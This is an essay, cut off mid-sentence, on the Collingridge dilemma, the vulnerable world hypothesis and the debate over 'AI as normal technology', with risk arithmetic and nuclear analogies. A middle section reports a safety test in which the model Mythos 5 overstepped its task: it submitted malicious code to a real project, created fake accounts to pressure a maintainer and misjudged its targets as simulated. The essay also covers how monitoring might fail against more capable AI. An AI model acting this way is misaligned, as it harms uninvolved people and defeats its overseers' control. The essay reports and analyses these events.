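A mistake can become too expensive to correct long before it is irreversible. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in 1980. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets it out roughly like this:

1. People can try to control a technology early, by predicting its effects, or later, by reacting to them.
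2. Early on, nobody can predict the effects reliably.
3. Later, so many other things depend on the technology that changing it is slow and costly.

Conclusion: attempts to control the technology fail either way.

Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution they would cause. Now the effects are obvious, but many people can't get to work or the shops without driving. People who wait for clear evidence of harm may get it only when they can do much less about the harm.

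He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover mistakes quickly and fix them cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that someone who can't predict a technology's effects can't tell how much flexibility is worth buying. Croy also thinks that people can usually predict effects to some degree. In 1990, for example, nobody could predict every effect of electric cars, but people could predict them much better than anyone in 1908 could have predicted the effects of petrol cars.

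The history of leaded petrol supports Croy. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous when leaded petrol went on sale, so ignorance only partly explains why the United States took over 70 years to ban the fuel for road vehicles.

### When harm becomes cheap

Police have always been able to follow a suspect's car, but following one all day takes several officers, so they could follow only a few people. A GPS tracker does the same job for much less money. In *United States v. Jones*, five Supreme Court justices wrote that tracking someone this way for 28 days violated a reasonable expectation of privacy, even though the person was in public.

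In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani used the costs of different tracking methods to turn this judgment into a rule. They proposed that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it makes surveillance ten times cheaper (Soltani, 2014, *The Cost of Surveillance*). Like a speed limit, the number is somewhat arbitrary, since a technique that makes surveillance nine times cheaper is hardly different, but courts need to draw a line somewhere.

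Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered an easy way to cause a nuclear explosion, using only a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, so few countries have built one. If anyone could make one at home, some people would destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

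Suppose one person in ten million would use a technology to cause serious harm. If 1,000 people have the means, the chance that any of them would do so is about 1 in 10,000. If 100 million people have the means, about ten of them probably would.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half the world's economic output for over a decade. Under the hypothesis, the world might avoid this if it becomes much better at stopping individuals before they act, or at getting countries to solve shared problems.

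Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed), but nobody has drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. The hypothesis that someone will draw one "at some point" is difficult to test because it sets no deadline. His possible remedy, surveillance close enough to prevent attacks with such a technology, is also dangerous because a government could use it to crush its opponents.

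Judging whether a falling cost creates this danger requires estimating how many people could carry out the whole attack, how many of them would want to, and how much damage each attack would do. Bostrom imagines a world in which a team of five semi-skilled people could make one small nuclear bomb in a year. He thinks most cities would probably survive in that world. But if the same effort could produce a deadly enough germ, a single successful team would kill billions.

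People sometimes overestimate the danger because one part of an attack has become easy. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a student at Princeton, designed an atomic bomb for a term paper using public documents, and the story raised fears that terrorists could do the same. But they would still have needed the plutonium, and as far as anyone knows, only governments have ever had nuclear weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and some trained scientists, yet when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain, though it killed 13 people with nerve gas two years later.

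### When everything fails together

Imagine 1,000 hospitals, each with its own computer system that breaks down one day in a hundred. On a typical day, about ten hospitals are without a working system, and others nearby can take their patients. Now suppose they all switch to one shared system that breaks down just as often. All 1,000 hospitals then fail together on about one day in a hundred, and none fail on the other days. The average is still ten hospitals a day, so someone who looked only at the average would miss the change.

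On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. These organisations had little in common except that they had all installed CrowdStrike's software.

It is useful to check what many users share and whether their backups depend on it too. If a shared program failed, a hospital that keeps paper records could carry on, but a second computer running the same program would not help.

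American corn provides examples of both a real risk from scale and an exaggerated one. By 1970, about 80 per cent of the crop shared a trait that made hybrid seed cheaper to produce. That year, a fungus that attacked plants with this trait destroyed about 15 per cent of the harvest. The government feared the disease would return and encouraged farmers to plant extra corn in 1971. But seed companies had begun replacing the vulnerable seed, the weather suited the fungus less, and the country ended up with more corn than it needed. Hansen and Tickner classed the 1971 response as one of their four genuine false positives.

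Relying on one system also has advantages, because a single repair can fix it everywhere. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the rest, and Boeing corrected the software responsible across the fleet.

### When defences grow as well

As a technology spreads, people often get better at protecting themselves from it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how this has happened with pollution. Countries let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before they began to clean them up. As the number of cars grew, it became easier to persuade people that the pollution needed controlling, and engineers showed they could do it at a reasonable price. According to the article, cleaner technology has roughly kept pace with growth, or slightly outpaced it.

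Wealth also helps limit deaths from disasters. In January 2010 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed at least 100,000 people in Haiti. The next month a magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile released about 500 times as much energy but killed about 525 people. The Haitian earthquake struck much closer to a capital city, but Chile was also richer and had enforced strict building codes for decades.

Air travel is probably the best example for optimists. In 2024 Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimated that a passenger's risk of being killed on a flight fell nearly 40-fold, from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Passenger numbers grew roughly tenfold between the early 1970s and 2019. Because safety improved faster than flying grew, far fewer people now die in crashes each year.

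The record on American roads is more mixed. In 1921 about 24 people died for every 100 million miles Americans drove, and by 2023 the figure was about 1.3. Driving had become about 19 times safer per mile, but Americans were driving about 60 times as far, so annual deaths had risen from about 13,000 to about 41,000.

Nuclear power has done much better than many people feared, including Collingridge, who considered it the worst case of his dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites a projection that about 4,000 people will die early from cancers caused by the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Pollution from American coal power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone, down from 23,600 in 2004 because of tighter controls. The article credits nuclear safety partly to fear, which meant that hardly anyone opposed strict precautions. It also warns that a few decades may be too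 short to judge the risk of rare disasters.

The same article finds that whether people already understand how a technology could cause harm matters more than whether the technology is new. Engineers can estimate the pollution from a new kind of engine because they know what burning fuel produces. The hardest environmental disputes have mostly involved newly discovered kinds of harm, such as the damage to the ozone layer from gases that had seemed safe.

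Fixing the damage later also works only if nature can recover. The air over a city clears fairly soon after its cars become cleaner. But Canada closed its cod fishery off Newfoundland in 1992 after decades of overfishing, and the cod had only partly recovered when the country allowed a small commercial catch again in 2024.

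## Is AI a technology like earlier ones?

Cars spread over several decades, which gave people time to write traffic laws, train drivers and clean up exhaust fumes. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes the best argument from precedent about AI, because it explains why earlier technologies changed society slowly and gives reasons to think the same causes still apply.

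In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are, and both of those transformed how people live. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species that may become far more intelligent than people. They predict that AI's largest effects will take decades, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

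### Why electricity took decades

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into stages:

- **Invention:** researchers develop new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots.
- **Innovation:** companies turn the methods into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code.
- **Diffusion:** people start to use the products, and then workplaces, laws and habits adapt to them.

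A breakthrough in the first stage has little effect on most people until the later stages are complete. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how American factories changed from steam to electricity between 1880 and 1930. A steam-powered factory had a central engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Many early buyers of electric motors put a large motor where the engine had been, and gained little. In 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories.

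The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* describes how factories spread out and let in more light. These changes required new buildings and new ways of working. A company that buys chatbot subscriptions for its staff and changes nothing else may be like a factory owner who replaced only the engine.

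Narayanan and Kapoor find similar delays with AI. A model that passes the bar exam may be of little use to a law firm, because legal work differs from answering exam questions. A tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because engineers could not let them learn by trial and error when errors could cause crashes.

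They say openly that they assume AI is similar enough to past technologies to spread in the same way, unless specific evidence shows otherwise. Their comparison does better on Paul Bartha's test for analogies than LeCun's train example, because they name a cause, the slowness of people and organisations, that is plainly still present.

Their argument about safety is mostly separate. They think safety depends on how much power an AI system has, which people can limit, rather than on its intelligence. A company can restrict which files the system can open, monitor what it does and audit it regularly. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send fake emails to steal passwords. The best defences are spam filters, browser warnings and staff training, rather than restrictions on who can write emails, and they work whether a person or an AI system wrote the message.

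### How this differs from "nothing new"

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor correct some readers who took their essay to mean that there was nothing to worry about. They expect AI to have social effects that nobody can predict, as cars and social media did. Most observers were surprised when chatbots encouraged some users' delusions, while the widespread AI election manipulation that many people had forecast did not happen.

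Narayanan and Kapoor's view is closest to the argument from past coping. But people who make that argument usually assume there will be time to adapt, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to expect it. They also don't assume that adaptation will be easy, and they want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harms that nobody foresaw.

The word "normal" has still drawn objections. Watters (2026), who is sceptical of AI in schools, objects to it in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* from the opposite side to most critics, because she does not want people to accept AI as normal. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they doubted it would get their point across.

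In November 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation to study how society adapts to AI. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) charts views about AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, while many people who want to protect existing professions and rules take only the bottlenecks seriously. Kapoor and his co-authors think too few people take both seriously.

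Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine. An enthusiast may say that AI will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic may answer that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. The sceptic is right about trials, but Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether people could make them faster. They also think existing institutions need serious reform, so they would disagree with anyone who says that nothing is new and existing institutions can handle AI as they are.

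### Who sets the pace?

The AI Futures Project is a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people at almost every task within a few years. Its members include Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay on coffee. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, but that the boldest users will determine how fast AI is adopted.

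A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis detector, but a doctor can open a chatbot on a phone during a break. The reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite another survey, in which about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. "Clinical decisions" can cover anything from checking a dose to making a diagnosis, so the two surveys may be measuring different uses.

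The figures for the whole economy are just as hard to interpret. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. In September 2026 its developer, OpenAI, reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products, or about one person in seven worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in 2025 that ChatGPT's growth slowed sharply after its first two months, but it later sped up.

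Productivity has changed much less. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the previous two years and close to the average since the 1940s.

Both sets of figures can be right, because someone who asks one question a week counts as a weekly user. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, cites research from 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used AI that generates text or images, but only for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of all working hours. If AI makes people 25 per cent more productive during those hours, total output per hour rises by:

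- Low estimate: 0.5% × 0.25 = 0.125%
- High estimate: 3.5% × 0.25 = 0.875%

A gain of that size would be hard to see in national figures, which also change for many other reasons. So the productivity data fit the prediction of slow diffusion, but they would also fit a technology that is about to have much larger effects. The historian Lee Vinsel (2026) is more confident, and in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* calls how people are adopting AI so normal that it is boring.

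These averages also have little bearing on the AI Futures Project's main argument. Its members are most concerned about AI companies, governments and armed forces. If AI companies used AI to make much better AI, the rest of the economy might look ordinary until shortly before everything changed. Slow diffusion is reassuring about dangers that depend on most people using AI, such as mass unemployment, but much less so about a cyberattack, which needs only one determined user.

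### Does AI act on its own?

Critics of the comparison say that AI differs from earlier technologies because it acts on its own, copies itself easily, replaces human judgement and may speed up its own development. Even some people who fear AI doubt that these features are entirely new. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which examines how AI might destroy civilisation, points out that automated planning, machines that learn from feedback and self-copying software all have long histories.

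In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left the internet connected, as was their standard practice at the time, and the test ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

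AISI (2026) reports that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted.

The institute's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced behaviour in models from other companies.

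Software has escaped its maker's control before. In 1988 a student named Robert Morris released a program that spread through the early internet much faster than he intended and disabled thousands of computers. Morris had written the steps his program followed, whereas Mythos 5 invented fake people and put pressure on a stranger without being told to. It is harder to make a machine safe by listing what it must not do when the machine can work out its own way around an obstacle.

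The incident also supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Mythos 5 could reach real people only because the testers had connected it to the internet, and the institute has since improved its barriers and monitoring. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains that how independently an AI system can act depends on the tools and permissions people give it as well as on the model. But the people who left the connection on were specialists in dangerous AI, and a busy company with no such specialists may well make worse mistakes.

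Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. Mythos 5 attacked a real project during a safety test, before anyone had given it a job to do. The test could count as a kind of deployment, since the model had internet access, but then deployment begins long before a product launches, which leaves less time to prepare for it.

How often models behave this way also matters. Anthropic had already found four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of model activity, which did not cover AISI's test and found no other case as serious. This suggests that such conduct is rare,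 but in most of the recorded activity the model probably had no opportunity to attack anyone. In AISI's test, the model did have the opportunity, and it went out of bounds about one time in five.

The AI Futures Project accepts that restrictions and monitoring can control today's AI, but expects them to fail against much more capable AI. Its members compare this to the difference between stopping ordinary criminals and stopping a foreign intelligence service. A good password usually stops a criminal, but a spy agency has many other ways in, so its opponents also have to make sure that their own staff are loyal. If AI stays easy to contain, Narayanan and Kapoor's methods may work indefinitely, though AISI's test shows that those methods already need more care than some experts took.

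### Is cheap copying new?

People have been copying software at almost no cost for decades, and printing presses made copying words cheap long before that. With AI, people can also copy skills. A hospital that wants a second surgeon has to find another person who has trained for years, but a company needs only more computing power to run a second copy of an AI model with all the skills of the first. Since one model can draft contracts, write programs and answer medical questions, copying it spreads many skills at once.

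The comparison with electricity is weaker because AI improvements can reach users much faster. A factory owner in 1900 had to wait for wires, motors and builders, but a developer can improve a chatbot overnight for hundreds of millions of people. Narayanan and Kapoor first thought that AI only felt faster than earlier technologies because people were living through it. In their guide, they accept that the difference is real, because high prices and slow connections gave people years to get used to the internet, and AI users don't have that time. They still think that learning to use AI well takes a long time.

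A faulty update to an AI system can spread as fast as a repair. In July 2025 an update to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, led it to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours. The company took the chatbot down and then restored it, and people resumed using it. One repair fixed every copy, but the faulty update had reached every user before the company noticed the problem.

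### Can a machine replace judgement?

An electric motor turns a drill, but a person decides where to drill. AI systems can now make some of those decisions, and the blogger theahura (2026) thinks the rest of the dispute depends on how far this goes. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura argues that if AI can do everything a person can do, only better, no jobs will be left for people. theahura sees no task as out of AI's reach, because companies can pay people to record themselves doing almost anything and then train a model on the recordings.

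AI may become good at a task without replacing the people whose job includes it, as radiology shows. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the work within five years. Narayanan points out that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and apparently not because anyone has identified a skill at which radiologists beat AI. Radiologists also talk to other doctors and take responsibility for diagnoses, and cheaper scans can lead doctors to order more.

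Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can go far beyond people in every kind of judgement. They predict that it will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits how well anyone can do. The AI Futures Project agrees that there is a limit, but sees no reason for it to lie at the level people have reached so far. The best pundits of 1980 had not reached it, since forecasters kept improving after the 1980s, when researchers began to measure who forecast well and to combine their predictions.

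Relying on AI that is usually right may also be dangerous. Kallel and El Louadi criticise a model of shared knowledge, which they explain with the example of a doctor who works through a difficult case. The doctor helps the patient and also learns something that may later help other doctors. If AI supplies the answer, the patient still benefits, but less new knowledge reaches the profession. The AI depends on that knowledge too, so its advice may eventually get worse.

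There is some evidence of the first step. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, questions on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter compared with similar sites. But programmers may have moved their discussions to private channels, and those who saved time may have used it to solve harder problems. Calculators and search engines also replaced some mental work, so AI differs from them partly in degree. It replaces a much wider range of mental work, including checking whether an answer makes sense.

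### Can AI speed up its own development?

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that no earlier technology could accelerate its own development without people. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but people have still done the research. If AI could do the research, each improvement might make the next one come sooner, which is known as recursive self-improvement.

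Of the four differences, this loop would weaken the argument from precedent the most. Slow diffusion protects people by giving them time, but AI companies can adopt their own inventions immediately because they have few rules to follow and their staff are expert users. The AI Futures Project expects the loop to begin within two to ten years of 2025.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in 2025 that researchers already used AI heavily and that its role would probably grow gradually. The AI Futures Project answered that gradual change can still be dangerous. Mount Everest's slopes are also gradual when measured a millimetre at a time, but skiing down them is dangerous.

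Narayanan and Kapoor thought that even self-improving AI would run into limits outside the computer. A better model cannot make a drug trial run faster, because patients take time to recover or fall ill. This argument is good for medicine but weaker for software, where an AI system can test a new idea in minutes. They acknowledged in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

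By November 2026, measuring progress towards self-improvement was the first item on their research agenda with Bommasani. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between two kinds of task. AI has improved rapidly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as writing a program that has to pass a test, but has done less well at open-ended work, such as choosing a research question and deciding whether the results mean anything. When they asked leading AI systems to carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

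That is evidence against the claim that AI could already replace AI researchers. But much of AI research is writing code and running experiments, which are easier to check. AI could therefore speed up the field a great deal while people still chose the questions, and a test of finished papers would not detect this speedup.

In the joint statement *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), members of both camps agreed that AI works mostly as a normal tool until someone builds a system with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. They disagree about how soon that will happen and how much would change afterwards. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that such long-range forecasts rest on assumptions that nobody can prove, including how far ahead it makes sense to predict. This criticism applies to both camps, because the expectation that AI will follow the pattern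 of electricity is also a long-range forecast.

### "Hacking is nothing new"

People can already measure some dangers from AI, such as hacking, without relying on these forecasts. Hacking is often called an old problem, and people did break into computers long before they had AI, as Robert Morris did with his worm in 1988. But the argument from past harms holds only if AI will not make break-ins much more common, more severe or harder to stop.

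We can test that assumption against software flaws, which hackers use to break into systems. In November 2026 the technology site Clubic reported figures from VulnCheck, a security company. By the middle of that month, people had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 per cent.

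The steady share sounds like good news, but it is a share of a much larger total. In round numbers:

| | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recorded flaws | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Share exploited | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Exploited flaws | 700 | 1,400 |

A security team would have had about twice as many exploited flaws to deal with, an increase that the percentage alone does not show. The number for 2026 may still rise, since attackers have had less time to use the newest flaws.

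This does not mean that hacking did twice as much damage, because criminals might use one flaw against millions of computers and another against a single office. Most of these flaws were already in the software, not created by AI, and it is better for a defender to find one before a criminal does. A year with a record number of discoveries could leave software safer than before if people fix the flaws quickly.

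The evidence on repairs is mixed. Krebs on Security, a news site, reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year. A large company can evidently speed up its repairs when AI speeds up the discoveries. But much of the world's software depends on small teams or unpaid volunteers. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that its AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that VulnCheck, in a critical review, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the people responsible for the software. On those figures, only about 4 per cent had been fixed.

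That figure probably makes the delay look worse than it is, because many of the reports are recent and some maintainers may have fixed a flaw without anyone updating the list. Still, if discoveries keep outpacing repairs, a backlog will build up, as it did for the repair team in the earlier example. People who say hacking is nothing new are right about its history, but the 2026 figures give little support to their premise that AI adds nothing much to it.

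### Measuring what AI adds

The useful part of the "nothing new" argument is that it asks for a comparison. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous instructions that are already in every library, the chatbot may have added little to the danger. This is what marginal risk measures. In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a paper about AI models that anyone can download and modify. Their method has six steps:

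1. Describe the threat, including who might cause the harm and how.
2. Estimate the risk without the new technology.
3. Identify the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the technology adds to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Someone who says "hacking is nothing new" has done only part of the second step, which is to check what people could already do without AI, and has gone no further. Someone who warns that a chatbot can explain how a virus spreads skips that step if they don't check what a search engine would provide.

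The method can lead to different answers for different harms. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues judged that the downloadable models of early 2024 added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools. They found a considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people, which had become much easier to make. They also found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped too many of the method's steps to show how much risk was new. Their judgement about software flaws is not a reliable guide to the models of 2026.

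AI companies use the same idea in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous abilities. Meta's framework of February 2025 assigns its most serious level of risk to models that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covers severe harms that are "net new", meaning people could not already have caused them in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost.

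These definitions keep companies from treating every unpleasant answer as a catastrophe. But the result depends on what a company counts as already available. Suppose that each new model adds 10 per cent to the risk of some attack, compared with the best model before it. A company could honestly report a small marginal risk every time. After ten models, the risk is:

- 1.1 × 1.1 × … (ten times) = 1.1^10 ≈ 2.6 times the original level

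Each comparison with the previous model is correct, but the baseline rises with every release, so nobody compares the tenth model with the world before the first. This is a form of the heap paradox, in which adding one grain never seems to make a heap, though adding many does. The baseline can rise even faster when several companies compete, because each can compare its model with those its rivals have already released.

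One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. OpenAI's framework measures how much more a model helps a novice make a biological or chemical weapon than the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, would. Against that baseline, all ten steps would count towards the total. But a fixed baseline gets harder to use over time, because researchers need a comparison group that works without AI, and ordinary search engines now include AI-written answers.

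A fixed baseline also doesn't settle what a company should do when a rival has already released something dangerous. Withholding a similar model may protect hardly anyone. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards in that situation if it says so publicly and judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards, arguing that the world might be less safe if it stopped while less careful companies carried on.

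## Do alarming analogies mislead in the same way?

Alarming comparisons can mislead for the same reasons as reassuring ones. While criticising the coffee argument, Scott Alexander noticed that he had accepted an alarming comparison himself, a story the computer scientist Stuart Russell tells when he warns about AI. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said in a speech that anyone who looked to atoms for a source of power was talking "moonshine". Less than a day later the physicist Leo Szilard, who had read about the speech, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had liked the story as a warning against being too sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. But like the coffee argument, it uses one mistaken prediction about something else to cast doubt on a prediction about AI.

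### What one failed denial proves

Rutherford was right about the method he knew. His laboratory split atoms by firing protons at their nuclei, which repel protons because both are positively charged. Nearly all the protons missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. Neutrons, which one of his colleagues had discovered the year before, have no charge and can enter a nucleus easily. Szilard realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the number of atoms splitting could double at each step. After 80 doublings, about 10^24 atoms would be splitting, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. He didn't know which element would do this, and uranium became the obvious candidate only after chemists in Berlin split it in December 1938.

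The story shows that a great expert's confident denial can be wrong, which answers anyone who treats such denials as final, but it is very weak evidence that any other denial is wrong. Physicists have long denied that anyone can build a perpetual motion machine, and every design so far has failed. Lists of failed denials, such as Lord Kelvin's dismissal of flying machines, leave out the correct ones, just as lists of foolish alarms leave out the sound ones. Experts have also made confident promises that failed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

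We can better judge a claim that something is impossible by looking at the reason for it. Physicists reject perpetual motion because conservation of energy rules out every possible design. Rutherford's reason ruled out only one way of releasing energy. So someone who says superintelligence is impossible should explain whether the obstacle applies to every kind of AI or only to the kinds that exist now.

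People can also have good reason to worry without expecting the experts to be wrong. Szilard later recalled that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10 per cent. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Rabi's argument depends on an estimate, though, and Fermi based his on what he knew about uranium rather than on a story about someone else's mistake.

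### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

People who warn about AI have compared it to aliens, octopuses and engineered viruses. Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, objects that such comparisons give listeners a vivid picture of AI without evidence that real AI systems fit it. In one of his examples, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra said on a podcast that a chimpanzee raised by people from infancy could tear off somebody's face as an adult, however cute it was and however well they treated it. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever, and suspects it was because the dog would have undermined her point.

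The two animals differ because people have bred dogs for thousands of years and mostly kept the friendly ones, but nobody has done this with chimpanzees. AI developers also select for good behaviour, which makes their models a little like dogs. But they can select only for behaviour they observe, and a model may act differently when it has more freedom. The test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project is better evidence about this than a comparison with either animal.

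Others compare AI training to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet many people now use contraception. AI that developers train towards one goal might likewise pursue another when its circumstances change. Barnett suggests comparing AI training with a person's lifetime learning instead. He quotes the researcher Quintin Pope, who points out that ancient and modern people are different individuals who learned from different surroundings. They are more like two AI systems with different training than one system that meets something new after its training. Pope's objection makes evolution a poor basis for forecasting what AI will do, but evolution is still an example of a process that selected for one thing and produced creatures that want another.

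Barnett accepts analogies that explain an unfamiliar idea. He also accepts comparisons as evidence if someone has searched for all the relevant cases, including those that don't fit. Mostly, though, he wants people to replace analogies with detailed arguments about AI. One reader replied that Barnett's own forecast, which extends current trends, also compares future AI with recent AI. That is true, but future AI will probably share far more causes with today's AI than with a chimpanzee.

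### Is AI like a nuclear weapon?

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, lists ten similarities between AI and nuclear weapons and ten features that only AI has. For example, both could cause a catastrophe, but only AI is developed mainly by private companies. Some of these features matter much more than others, so counting them doesn't show how well the comparison holds. Klyman and Piliero concentrate on those that affect whether governments can control the technology.

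Comparing AI to nuclear weapons is useful in one respect, because both need scarce physical supplies. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and an advanced AI model needs large numbers of specialised chips. But a country can run nuclear power stations without making material for bombs, so inspectors know what to look for. Peaceful and dangerous AI can't be separated in this way, since the same system might help one person find a medicine and another make a nerve poison. A finished model is also a computer file, and once a company publishes it, nobody can recall the copies. Klyman and Piliero therefore want governments to agree on how they will use AI, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their ships would avoid dangerous manoeuvres at sea.

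These differences make AI harder to control than nuclear weapons, so they are no reason to worry less about it. Another difference is that nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities before most people had heard of them. AI has not caused mass deaths, so there is less direct evidence for estimating its danger.

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack criticise the comparison for another reason in *Today's AI Threat*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They argue that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. They prefer a comparison with nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the war. They write that AI is already disrupting society through disinformation and social media algorithms that increase polarisation.

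The comparison with nuclear winter is useful for suggesting where to look for harm, since damage may spread slowly from one system to another, but it can't show how much harm to expect. Scientists have disagreed since the 1980s about how severe a nuclear winter would be, and even a firm answer would describe the effects of smoke on crops, not the size of a new risk.

### Can a poor likeness still be useful?

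Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, defends the nuclear comparison against critics who think the two technologies are too different. She searched academic databases and the web for works that use nuclear history to recommend ways of governing AI, and found more in their reference lists. The 43 works cover early attempts to control a new technology, rivalry between countries, international agreements, and domestic safety rules.

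Works that compare AI to nuclear technology usually justify the comparison by pointing out that both came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, affect the balance of power and could do enormous harm. They also acknowledge large differences. Inspectors would find software harder to track than uranium, AI is developing faster, and private companies lead the work. People also don't agree about AI's dangers the way they agreed about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

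Hatz finds that researchers use the comparison in three ways that don't require a close likeness:

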